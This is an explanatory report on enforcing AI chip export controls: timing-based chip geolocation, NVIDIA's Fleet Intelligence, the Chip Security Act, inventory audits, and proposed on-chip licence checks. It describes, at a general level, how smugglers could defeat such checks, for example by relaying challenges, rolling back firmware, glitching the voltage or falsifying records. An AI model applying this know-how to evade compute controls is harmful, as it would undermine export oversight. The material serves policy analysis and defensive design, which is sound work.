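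Radio signals in air travel at about 300 km per millisecond, roughly 50% faster than light in fibre. An auditor who suspects that the operator has built a radio link should use this higher speed. A 10 ms round trip then means the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

Suppose the invented fleet is in southern Malaysia, 30 km from an auditor's server in Singapore. A direct fibre would carry a signal there and back in 0.3 ms. On an afternoon when the network is busy, chip 0417 takes 10 ms to answer, which puts it within 1,000 km of the server. That area includes Jakarta and the whole Malay Peninsula south of Thailand. The auditor repeats the challenge a hundred times, and the fastest answer takes 2 ms, which lowers the limit to 200 km. One fast answer is enough to set this limit, because the chip must have been within 200 km to send it, and the slower answers show only that the network was busy.

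Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore. If chip 0417 were there, a reply would take at least 26 ms by fibre, or about 17 ms by radio, so a 2 ms reply rules out Hong Kong. But it doesn't show that the chip is in the right building, or even in Malaysia, because some Indonesian islands also lie within 200 km of Singapore. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, since the chip must be inside every server's circle, but the result is still a region.

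That is good enough when the forbidden country is far away, but it works badly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in well under 1.5 ms to rule out Chinese territory, and ordinary network delays could easily take that long.

The time the chip takes to sign causes a similar problem. If signing takes between 15 and 25 ms, the auditor can safely subtract only 15 ms, and the remaining time can add up to 1,000 km to the estimated distance. One remedy is to sign before the timed test. The chip and the server agree on a shared secret, which the chip confirms with a signature from its identity key. During the test, the chip then needs to do only a short calculation from the nonce and the secret. This works only if the secret stays in the part of the chip that protects the identity key.

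The timing check depends on the chip signing each challenge with its private key. Without a signature, the operator could leave a cheap computer in the Malaysian building to answer quickly while the accelerators ran in Hong Kong. Requiring a signature forces the operator to relay each challenge to the real chip, which adds a measurable delay. The nonce must also be unpredictable, or the distant chip could sign it early and the local computer could have the answer ready. If the local computer had a copy of the private key, it could sign challenges itself, and the timing would no longer show where the chip is.

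The auditor must also measure the delay on its own server, because the operator could falsify a delay reported by software on the operator's machine.

If a chip's fastest answer takes 30 ms, the auditor can't tell whether the chip is in Hong Kong or next door on a bad connection. An operator who wanted to hide something could keep the connection slow and blame the network. A scheme like this therefore needs to make operators responsible for providing a fast answer, and to require a site visit for those who can't.

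### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest commercial product to an inventory audit, though it is mainly a maintenance tool. It alerts operators to overheating, memory errors and idle machines, and NVIDIA offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. NVIDIA described the service as optional software that customers install themselves when it announced it in December 2025, and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

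NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* sets out how an operator enrols a machine:

1. The operator installs a small program, the host agent, on each server.
2. It creates an enrolment token, chooses how long the token stays valid, and uses it to connect the agent to NVIDIA's service.
3. Between one and five minutes later the server appears in the operator's online inventory, with its location marked as unassigned.
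4. The operator assigns the server to a "compute zone", which can be a data centre, a state or a country.

From then on the agent sends data about the server, its GPUs and its network connections almost continuously. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the service also runs an integrity check. The agent collects signed evidence from each GPU, NVIDIA's attestation service compares it with the reference values, and Fleet Intelligence records a pass or a fail. The agent can't change any settings on the machine. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it sends.

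Press accounts differ on how much of this reaches NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware reported that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, while other outlets describe a tool that NVIDIA uses to verify where chips are. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the readings go to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and customers log in there to see them. It is less clear what NVIDIA may do with an individual customer's records, although it says it will gather anonymous data on faults from all users to help predict failures. Both press accounts could be right about location, since the only location in the user guide is the compute zone, which a customer may have left blank.

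For an auditor, the important question is which of the records an operator could falsify:

| Record | Where it comes from | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of a Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU | Evidence that the GPU signs | The GPU's key and NVIDIA's certificates |
| Identity of a Hopper GPU | The host agent | The operator's good faith |
| Temperature, power, workload level, errors | The host agent | The operator's good faith |
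| Compute zone | The operator's own entry | The operator's good faith |

The operator controls the server that runs the agent, and could replace the agent with a version that sends invented readings. The GPU's signature is the only part the operator can't forge. Blackwell and Vera Rubin are NVIDIA's two newest generations, and Hopper, the generation before them, includes the H100. Attestation in Fleet Intelligence also requires confidential-computing mode to be off, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. A tenant who wants to hide its data from the operator may insist on that mode, and an auditor would then have to check those GPUs another way.

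These gaps matter because smugglers have already moved many older chips. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence can list the H100s but not attest them, and it doesn't support the A100 or AD102 generations.

The compute zone is the weakest record for an export audit. An operator could assign a server in Hong Kong to a zone called "Malaysia", and the user guide describes no measurement that would show the location was wrong. Neither the guide nor NVIDIA's technical introduction to the service mentions a timed challenge. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had developed software to estimate a GPU's location partly from network delay, so the company may have a method that its public documentation omits.

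Some of the settings would also need to change before a regulator could rely on the records. They are sensible for customers looking after their own machines, but an audit has to assume that the customer might be lying. The operator decides which servers to enrol, so a machine it leaves out never shows up as missing. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the operator can choose another period. The operator can also download its inventory as a spreadsheet, but an auditor should get the file directly from NVIDIA's server because the operator could edit its own copy.

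### From an optional tool to a condition of business

NVIDIA has made the service less optional in two steps. The first applied to cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official NVIDIA partners, which brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, wrote that these companies now had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA had not clarified whether existing partners must enrol too.

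NVIDIA took the second step on 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify publicly before a Senate committee. It announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the service. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA will also visit sites after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be. CBS News reports that the requirement covers "some" of these providers, but other outlets imply that it covers all of them.

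NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, NVIDIA itself operates hundreds of thousands. The 100,000 figure doesn't distinguish GPUs that the service can attest from those it can only list, or GPUs in the United States from those abroad. NVIDIA also hasn't said how many GPUs the overseas neoclouds own, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them the service covers.

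TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA also gave no start date and didn't say how it will verify location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. NVIDIA can obviously penalize a customer by refusing to sell it more chips, but it hasn't said when it would do so.

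The requirement could still make a scheme like the alleged one harder to run. A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers and calls itself a cloud provider would have to show thousands of GPUs responding every day. It could claim for a while that the servers were still in boxes, but after a few months that claim would be a reason to send an inspector to power them on. The requirement would not cover a buyer that poses as some other kind of business or one that buys second-hand from a neocloud, unless NVIDIA extends it to them.

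The service also does not show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia without anyone moving it, which is why the United States has separate rules on remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

A company can end a voluntary scheme whenever it wants. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement in the US. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 with supporters from both parties.

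The bill has become more flexible since then. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* says the original version would have required every covered chip to have a security mechanism with location verification before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced that text and approved the new version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the indictment over the replica servers. Under the committee's version, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanisms could include on-site audits, location trackers or legal attestations, which are declarations signed by a person rather than cryptographic attestations. In early December, Eastland described the version in the annual defence bill as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring.

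The committee's version would have let exporters choose something close to what they do now. The defendants in the March case allegedly tried to get around on-site audits by using replicas, and signed declarations by using false end-user documents. Exporters could therefore satisfy a rule based on these safeguards and learn very little about where their chips were. Much would depend on how strictly the Commerce Department defined an audit, for instance whether inspectors had to switch the machines on.

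The sponsors present the bill as a response to smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga said the bill would spread the best existing security practices and encourage new technology. The findings in the 2025 text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), also include an argument aimed at exporters. They suggest that better detection could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

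According to Eastland, NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. The objection is weak for an inventory check, because NVIDIA already sells chips whose identity can be verified and runs a service that verifies it every day. It is stronger for location. Delay measurements can rule out a distant country but can't be expected to identify a building, and NVIDIA hasn't explained how it will locate chips. The objection is also reasonable for older chips, which Fleet Intelligence cannot attest. These techniques could support a law requiring exporters to notice when a large number of new chips stop responding, but not one requiring proof of the exact location of every exported chip.

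Cost is harder to judge. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to create enough work for ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The list doesn't include site inspections, so exporters would presumably have to arrange and pay for those. The budget office also expects the Act to lead to more refusals of export licences. It didn't estimate what exporters would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because under the budget rules a condition for getting an export licence doesn't count as a mandate on business. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the industry could afford tracking.

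By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute the push for stricter controls that month to a scandal involving Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the three bills needed to go into the final text. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed very little at that stage. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then have to write the rules that determine what an exporter must be able to prove.

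### Auditing the invented fleet

Suppose an auditor now checks the hypothetical fleet in Malaysia. The auditor takes the list of expected chips from the maker's delivery records, because an operator that had sold some chips could leave them off its own list. The server in Singapore challenges all 9,216 chips. Within an hour, 9,150 return valid signatures, each from a different key and with a fastest round trip of about 2 ms. So 9,150 genuine chips are within 200 km of Singapore, and 66 are unaccounted for.

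Sixty-six is 0.7% of the fleet, which on its own is not alarming. Machines fail, technicians take servers apart, and software crashes. Some of the 66 may need only a second attempt. But 66 chips would also fill most of a rack in someone else's data centre. The explanations look identical from Singapore, and the auditor has to ask for different evidence for each:

| Possible explanation | What would confirm it |
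|---|---|
| The agent crashed, or the network connection failed | The chip answers after the operator fixes the fault |
| The server is off for repair, or the chip is a spare | The operator powers it up and the chip answers |
| The chip went back to the maker | The maker has a record of receiving that chip |
| The chip is dead and still on site | The maker examines the part |
| The operator sold the chip or moved it to another site | The chip answers from the new place, and the records agree |
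| The operator is keeping the chip off the network to avoid the audit | It answers only after the auditor insists on seeing it |
| Someone stole it or smuggled it abroad | Nobody can produce it |

The best way to distinguish innocent explanations from suspicious ones is to issue a second challenge with a new nonce, time the answer and set a deadline. A chip that was merely switched off can pass this test, but one in another country can pass only if someone brings it back.

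Suppose the auditor allows two days. The operator restarts some software, and 31 chips respond. Another 17 respond once technicians have reassembled their servers. The maker confirms that 12 of the others are in its repair centre. Of the remaining six, the operator has two on dead boards in a cupboard and cannot explain the other four.

The dead boards are harder to check because a dead chip can't sign anything, so the auditor has to rely on the label again. A smuggler could collect broken boards, relabel them and present them in place of the missing chips. The maker can examine the boards and may still be able to identify the chips if the fuses are readable. The auditor can also compare the number of dead chips with the usual failure rate for that model. Two would be normal in a fleet of this size, but two hundred in a month would be unexpected.

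Two days is also long enough to fly a few chips back from Hong Kong, so an operator who knew the audit date could bring them back for it and send them away afterwards. The auditor should therefore repeat the challenge at random times and compare the lists of missing chips. With ordinary faults, the list changes from week to week as technicians repair some machines and others break. A fault is not a good explanation if the same four chips are missing every time or appear only for announced inspections.

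The auditor can then give the maker and the Commerce Department four serial numbers and the date each chip last responded. Investigators can look for the chips, and any verifier that later receives a response from one of them will identify it. Until then, whoever has the chips can keep using them.

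## Building a licence check into the chip

The four chips that the auditor couldn't find will keep working for whoever has them. If every chip needed a new licence each week, those four would stop within days because nobody would renew their licences. But the check would have to run on hardware that a smuggler can take apart at leisure. Researchers have proposed three places to put the check: in the firmware of existing chips, in thousands of small circuits spread across a new chip, and in a separate processor that controls the data going in and out.

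### A check in existing firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest check that could reach chips already in use. His licence is a small file with four parts:

- The device ID identifies the only chip that can use the licence.
- The licence ID is a number that increases with every new licence.
- The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
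- The signature comes from the regulator, which is the issuer in this design, and covers everything else in the file.

A chip with this firmware goes through the following steps:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that its maker signed the firmware and that the firmware is no older than a minimum version.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence. The device ID has to match, the licence ID has to be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance has to be a sensible number, and the signature has to fit the regulator's public key.
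3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message and refuses to compute until it gets one that does.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its ID as used, then adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would invalidate the maker's signature. In step 4, the chip records the licence's ID before granting the allowance because, in the reverse order, a power cut between the two would leave the licence ready to use again.

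Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

which is about 6.8 days. For the invented fleet, the regulator would have to sign roughly one licence a minute. A chip loses whatever remains on its meter when it powers down, so a technician who switches off chip 0417 after two days wastes almost five days of its allowance. To avoid that, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner can't.

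An owner who wants to run the chip without a licence can tamper with the firmware, the licences or the meter. Secure Boot rejects altered firmware, and the minimum version number blocks genuine firmware that predates the licence check. The record of used licences prevents reuse only if the owner can't replace it with an earlier copy, so Petrie prefers storing it in one-time fuses to storing it in ordinary flash memory, though a chip may have few fuses to spare. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a nonce at every start and accept only a licence made for that nonce. The firmware can detect tampering with the meter by comparing several readings, and cancel the remaining allowance if they are inconsistent.

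These defences need hardware support, and NVIDIA's public documents confirm only some of it:

| Hardware feature | Importance, according to Petrie | Evidence for NVIDIA's H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware with a minimum version | High | NVIDIA's product brief confirms both |
| Permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite | High, unless the chip requests a licence at every start | Implied, since the chip must keep the minimum version somewhere, but the free space is unknown |
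| Attestation of the minimum version and of licence use | Medium | The chip can attest its firmware, but Petrie wasn't sure whether this includes the minimum version |
| Several usage meters to compare | Medium | Petrie expects several clocks but cites no document |
| Protection against tampering, or visible signs of it | Medium | None cited |

Someone also has to install the update. A smuggler won't, so the design does nothing about chips that are already missing. For chips in legitimate hands, Petrie suggests legally requiring owners to update, or denying those who don't their warranty and easy approval for future purchases.

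Physical attacks are the main weakness. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the most common one disturbs the chip's supply voltage during start-up so that the signature check wrongly succeeds. Chips can be designed to resist this by repeating the check and comparing the results. Petrie says a firmware design can't stop such attacks completely, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These difficulties may make an order of 2,400 smuggled chips unattractive, but they wouldn't protect chip 0417 from a laboratory that wanted only one chip.

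### Two commercial precedents

A mistake in the maker's own software could be cheaper to exploit than any physical attack, because the same exploit works on every chip that accepts the software. NVIDIA has restricted its own products before, when it limited cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler to build, since the mining limit had to recognise one type of work, while a licence check stops all work. But a chip will run any firmware that has the maker's signature and a high enough version number, even if the release is faulty.

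Suppose version 12 of the licensing firmware has a bug that lets a chip run without a licence, and version 13 fixes it. An honest operator installs version 13 and raises the minimum version, so the chip can't go back to version 12. A smuggler whose chip still has a lower minimum can load version 12, which has a genuine signature, and keep it indefinitely. The regulator can't force an update through the next licence, because the chip no longer needs a licence to run. Petrie recommends thorough tests before each release, independent reviewers, and rewards for people who report flaws privately.

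Intel On Demand, which sells licences for processor functions, is a closer match in form. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) notes that RAND compared Intel's system with a scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The comparison supports the claim that a company can sell and manage licences for functions inside a finished chip, but it provides little evidence about security. A customer who gets around Intel's check gains an unpaid function on a processor that was already useful. An AI chip in RAND's scheme is almost worthless without a licence, so its holder has a much stronger reason to attack the check.

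### Thousands of checks in the silicon

In the firmware design, an attacker has to defeat only one check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the ordinary logic of a new chip. Each block checks its own licences and does a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data. A block with no allowance stops doing its job, and the chip's results are then wrong. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

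Each block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip passes it to the issuer, probably through the owner.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the maker has built into the circuit, and increases its allowance.
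5. Each time the block does its job, it subtracts one from the allowance. At zero it stops.

The chip can shut down without receiving an order, which is useful because a smuggler could stop an order from arriving by keeping the chip offline and shielding it from radio signals. The blocks also contain no secret, so scanning one would not help anyone forge a licence.

However, a nonce in this design doesn't show which chip it came from. Someone with the four missing chips could send those chips' nonces to an accomplice at a licensed data centre, who could submit them in place of nonces from four idle machines. The issuer could detect the swap only if each chip signed its batch of nonces with its identity key. The scheme would then depend partly on one key and one security processor, the kind of single target the blocks were meant to avoid.

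The blocks need little space. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. The whole block takes some 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough once designers add protection against voltage disturbances and against attackers who learn secrets by measuring power use. But blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors. It may be harder to fit thousands of blocks into a layout where signals have to arrive on time.

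Each nonce has to be new, or an old licence would work again. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for every block over five years. That makes 3.65 × 10¹² licences, although the paper gives 36 × 10¹², which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because even with the larger total, the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁵.

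The load on the issuer is a more serious problem. If each of the invented fleet's 9,216 chips had 10,000 blocks and every block needed a licence a day, the issuer would have to sign about 92 million licences daily, or 1,070 a second, compared with one a minute for the firmware design. Every allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off, so after a power cut at the data centre the fleet would need all 92 million licences at once. An issuer that could only keep up with the daily average would take a whole day to get the fleet running again.

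Every nonce also has to be sent out of the building. Petrie puts the data at around 10 kB, presumably for each chip. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is enough for several hundred blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 kB. A network can easily carry either amount, but Petrie acknowledges that operators who keep their machines offline may worry about leaks. Their worry is reasonable, because a random number looks just like encrypted data.

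Having many blocks helps against some kinds of attack and not others:

| Class of attack | Countermeasure | Do many blocks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A fresh nonce for each licence | No, every block needs this protection |
| Running work only through unguarded parts of the chip | A layout in which every data path crosses several blocks | Yes |
| Causing errors with voltage or lasers | Detectors, and checks at unpredictable times | Yes, the attack has to succeed thousands of times |
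| Editing the circuit | Security logic placed right beside the logic it controls | Yes |
| Adding a back door during design or manufacture | Audits, and dismantling a sample of finished chips | No, one change to the design can affect every block |
| Breaking the signature method or stealing the issuer's key | Several types of block, and several signers | Only if the blocks differ |

Petrie suggests mixing types of block to guard against a flaw common to all of them. Some could use a stored counter instead of random numbers. Others could share a secret key with the issuer, which avoids the risk that a quantum computer breaks today's signatures but gives attackers a secret to look for. In a third type, which uses no cryptography, the block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and the nonce specifies which 50 the licence must contain. Each licence exposes some of these bits, so up to half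 are known after a hundred licences, and the issuer would have to use these blocks sparingly.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Firmware and security blocks both require the chip's designer to change the chip or its code. Petrie and Aarne describe a system, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), that treats the AI chip as a sealed unit and puts the check beside it. An auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor, would sit on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. A secure enclosure would surround the processor and the chip.

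Because the guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, it could apply rules more detailed than switching the chip on or off. For example, it could check how many chips are working together or how much computation went into a model. Enforcement is optional, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion report. An owner could use the processor only to prove claims about how the chip has worked. If the parties want enforcement, Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify a minimum version of the rules. The processor would block the chip if its licence ran out or its rules were older than that version.

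The designers prefer open-source hardware for the guarantee processor, so that rival countries can inspect it. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third, which makes a back door in one of them less useful. The trade-off is that an attacker who took control of the guarantee processor, or cut it out of the data path, would free the whole chip from the licence check at once.

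All data leaving the enclosure needs encryption so that nobody can read or alter it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and comparing the total with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second:

| Data to encrypt | Rate | Share of the chip's computing capacity | Equivalent in the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
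| Traffic to the server and the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 45 chips |
| Fast links between neighbouring chips | 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 314 chips |
| Traffic between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% | 1,047 chips |

(The paper's formula for the first row repeats the memory rate by mistake, but its answer of 0.5% fits the 128 GB/s given elsewhere in the paper.)

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% normally and 5% to satisfy a regulation. By that standard, encrypting the memory traffic is too expensive unless dedicated circuits do it more cheaply. The figures also cover only encryption, and Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through another processor.

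The cheapest place for the check is therefore the edge of the network, and Petrie and Aarne favour adapting the network card, which data centres can already buy from more than one supplier. But a network card doesn't handle the fast links inside a rack. In the invented fleet, it could cut one rack off from the others, but the 72 chips inside might still be able to work together.

If inspectors can visit, the enclosure only needs to show damage. If nobody can visit, it has to detect an intrusion and permanently disable the chip before the intruder reaches the guarantee processor. This requires sensors and a battery, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive machine. CNAS similarly expected in 2024 that early chips would rely on occasional inspections and that later ones would have enough protection to make inspections less necessary.

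The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, so air or coolant must pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are also difficult. If each enclosure holds one rack of the invented fleet and 1% of the chips fail in a year, about half of the 128 racks would contain at least one dead chip by the end of the year. Opening an enclosure for repairs creates an opportunity to tamper, but keeping it sealed means the operator has to buy spare chips in advance and leave the dead ones inside.

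Petrie and Aarne judge from public evidence that the best existing enclosures, which protect small cryptographic modules, are very hard to defeat, but that a state could probably defeat them at an unknown cost per device. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that the current US standard for such modules, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written specifically with state attackers in mind.

### Cycles, operations or time

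The three designs measure different things. The firmware design counts clock cycles. A security block counts how many times it does its own small job. A guarantee processor can count arithmetic operations, or use a clock or cycle counter to limit how long the chip runs between licences.

If chip 0417 gets a licence meant to last 6.8 days at full speed, how long it actually lasts depends on whether it is measured in operations, clock cycles or calendar time. At an H100's peak rate, 6.8 days of work is about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Real jobs rarely keep a chip at its peak, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it averages 40% of the peak, a licence for that many operations lasts 17 days. A licence in cycles still lasts 6.8 days, since the clock keeps running while the chip waits, though it would last longer if the operator slowed the clock. A licence in calendar time runs out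 after 6.8 days even if the chip has been switched off.

Limiting a licence by calendar time seems best for stopping smuggled chips, because the holder can't save up the allowance by leaving the chip idle. But the chip then needs a clock that keeps running without outside power and that the holder can't set back. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the guarantee processor, called for a clock inside the tamper detection for this reason. Petrie chose cycles for the firmware design because every AI chip can already count them and the count roughly tracks time.

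Security blocks are the least convenient to meter. A block that adds numbers may run billions of times while another, in a less active part of the chip, runs a few thousand times. To grant one day's use, an issuer would have to estimate a separate allowance for each kind of block or give all of them a very large one.

Measuring a licence in operations makes sense when the aim is to limit how much computation goes into one AI model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences of this type, in which a national regulator or treaty body would set a quota of operations for each chip. A quota per chip can't limit a model by itself because the developer can add more chips, so someone also has to add up the operations across the whole cluster.

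Petrie and Aarne show why chips can't simply add up each other's operation counts. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a reported total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, counting its own operations twice. So each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that may have contributed to its data. When it receives another count for the same chip, it keeps the higher number instead of adding the two. At about 28 bytes a chip, the record for the whole invented fleet would take roughly 260 kB.

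A developer could still split one large job into several by saving a half-trained model, starting a new job and loading the model as if it were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data, or that the system could make chips wait months before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per job and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations would spend more than two years waiting. The wait would also seriously inconvenience honest developers with new data.

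### How close anyone is to building one

Petrie wrote or co-wrote all three designs. In an outside assessment in April 2026, Ansari sorted the proposals into four levels of readiness. Ansari placed on-chip metering, embedded off-switches, the guarantee processor and hardware-enforced licensing at the second-lowest level, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. A licence check that builds on the security features of current commercial chips was one level higher, because engineers could develop it without fundamental research. If it had to withstand a state with physical possession of the chip, it was back at the second-lowest level. Ansari also rated remote disablement as speculative on political grounds, because many countries would refuse to depend on chips that another country could switch off.

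The ratings come from published work rather than tests, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Even so, the ratings fit what has happened. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that engineers could produce a trial version of the firmware check in three months and a sturdier one in six. No chip maker appears to have released either. The estimate may still have been right, since only the maker can sign the firmware and nobody has required one to build the check.

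New hardware would take much longer. According to Ansari, CNAS estimated that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. On that timeline, if a maker started in January 2027, the restricted chips would replace older ones for this work between late 2030 and late 2034. A network card or enclosure that operators could add to existing machines might be ready in two to four years, but only if it proved easy to fit.

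A few people have built or simulated parts of these systems. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which helps to monitor the chip but doesn't check a licence. In an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) wrote and tested circuit code for an authenticated off-switch in two small GPU designs. The switch acts on a shutdown order, so it wouldn't stop a smuggled chip that the order never reached.

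In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated slowing an NVIDIA A100 without stopping it. Restricting the chip's fast internal memory cut its speed on typical AI calculations by up to 80%. The method needed very little extra circuitry, and performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. If a licence arrives late, slowing a chip is less disruptive than halting it. But an 80% cut would leave the invented fleet with the output of about 1,800 normal chips, enough for a good deal of serious work. RAND's cut to 1% would leave the equivalent of 92.

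The chip makers' attitude may matter more than any of these results. NVIDIA has called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and contrasts it with optional software that customers manage themselves. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's key, no chip with his security blocks could ever get another licence, so he recommends keeping several backups in different places. With the firmware design, the maker could recover from such a loss by signing an update that contains a new public key, but the security blocks have the old key built into the silicon to stop smugglers from replacing it, so the maker can't replace it either.

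## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing permissions

A licence check can stop a chip only if someone declines to sign its next licence. Petrie treats that decision as out of scope for his security blocks. He mentions only in a footnote that national regulators or the members of an international agreement could make it. But the owner of a fleet of chips would probably care more about the decision than about the circuits. The owner needs to know what to submit, who can refuse a licence, and how long the chips would keep running after a refusal or a breakdown at the issuer.

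### What an applicant has to show

In the simplest procedure Petrie describes, the owner collects its chips' device IDs and sends them to the regulator by email or through a web page. The regulator can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If it approves, it signs the licences and passes them to the chip maker, whose existing servers deliver them. This way, the maker can't approve anyone by accident, and the regulator doesn't have to run a large computer service.

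Licences need little protection during delivery, because each one works on only one chip and any alteration invalidates its signature. An operator that keeps its machines offline could carry a week's licences for the whole hypothetical fleet into the building on a memory stick.

A list of IDs is weak evidence that an operator still has the chips, though, because it would also know the IDs of any chips it had secretly sold. If the operator of the invented fleet had sold the four missing chips, it could keep applying for their licences and forward the files to the buyer. The issuer therefore has good reason to require a response from the chip itself before each renewal.

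A workable scheme would probably split the application in two. An official would check the legal facts once for each owner, such as proof of purchase, the export licence and the address of the site. The renewals would have to be automatic, since the invented fleet needs about one a minute. Before signing, the issuer's server could check four things:

- The chip signs a new nonce, and the answer arrives quickly enough for the chip to be in the right region.
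- The chip runs approved firmware and can't go back to an older version with a known flaw.
- The chip has used up its earlier licences, apart from any reserve that the issuer allows.
- Nobody has reported the chip stolen or missing.

Petrie suggests using attestation to confirm the firmware version and which licences have been used. The timed answer would come from the same exchange as an inventory audit, so a regulator that had already built either system would have most of what it needed for the other.

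### Who should sign

The chip's maker is the most convenient issuer because it has a record of every chip it has made and already runs servers that its customers use. But it would be judging its own customers, and Petrie thinks makers probably shouldn't make these decisions. He gives the example of a maker that approves a questionable buyer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. The risk of losing sales seems an even stronger temptation, since a customer whose chips stop working may place its next large order with a competitor.

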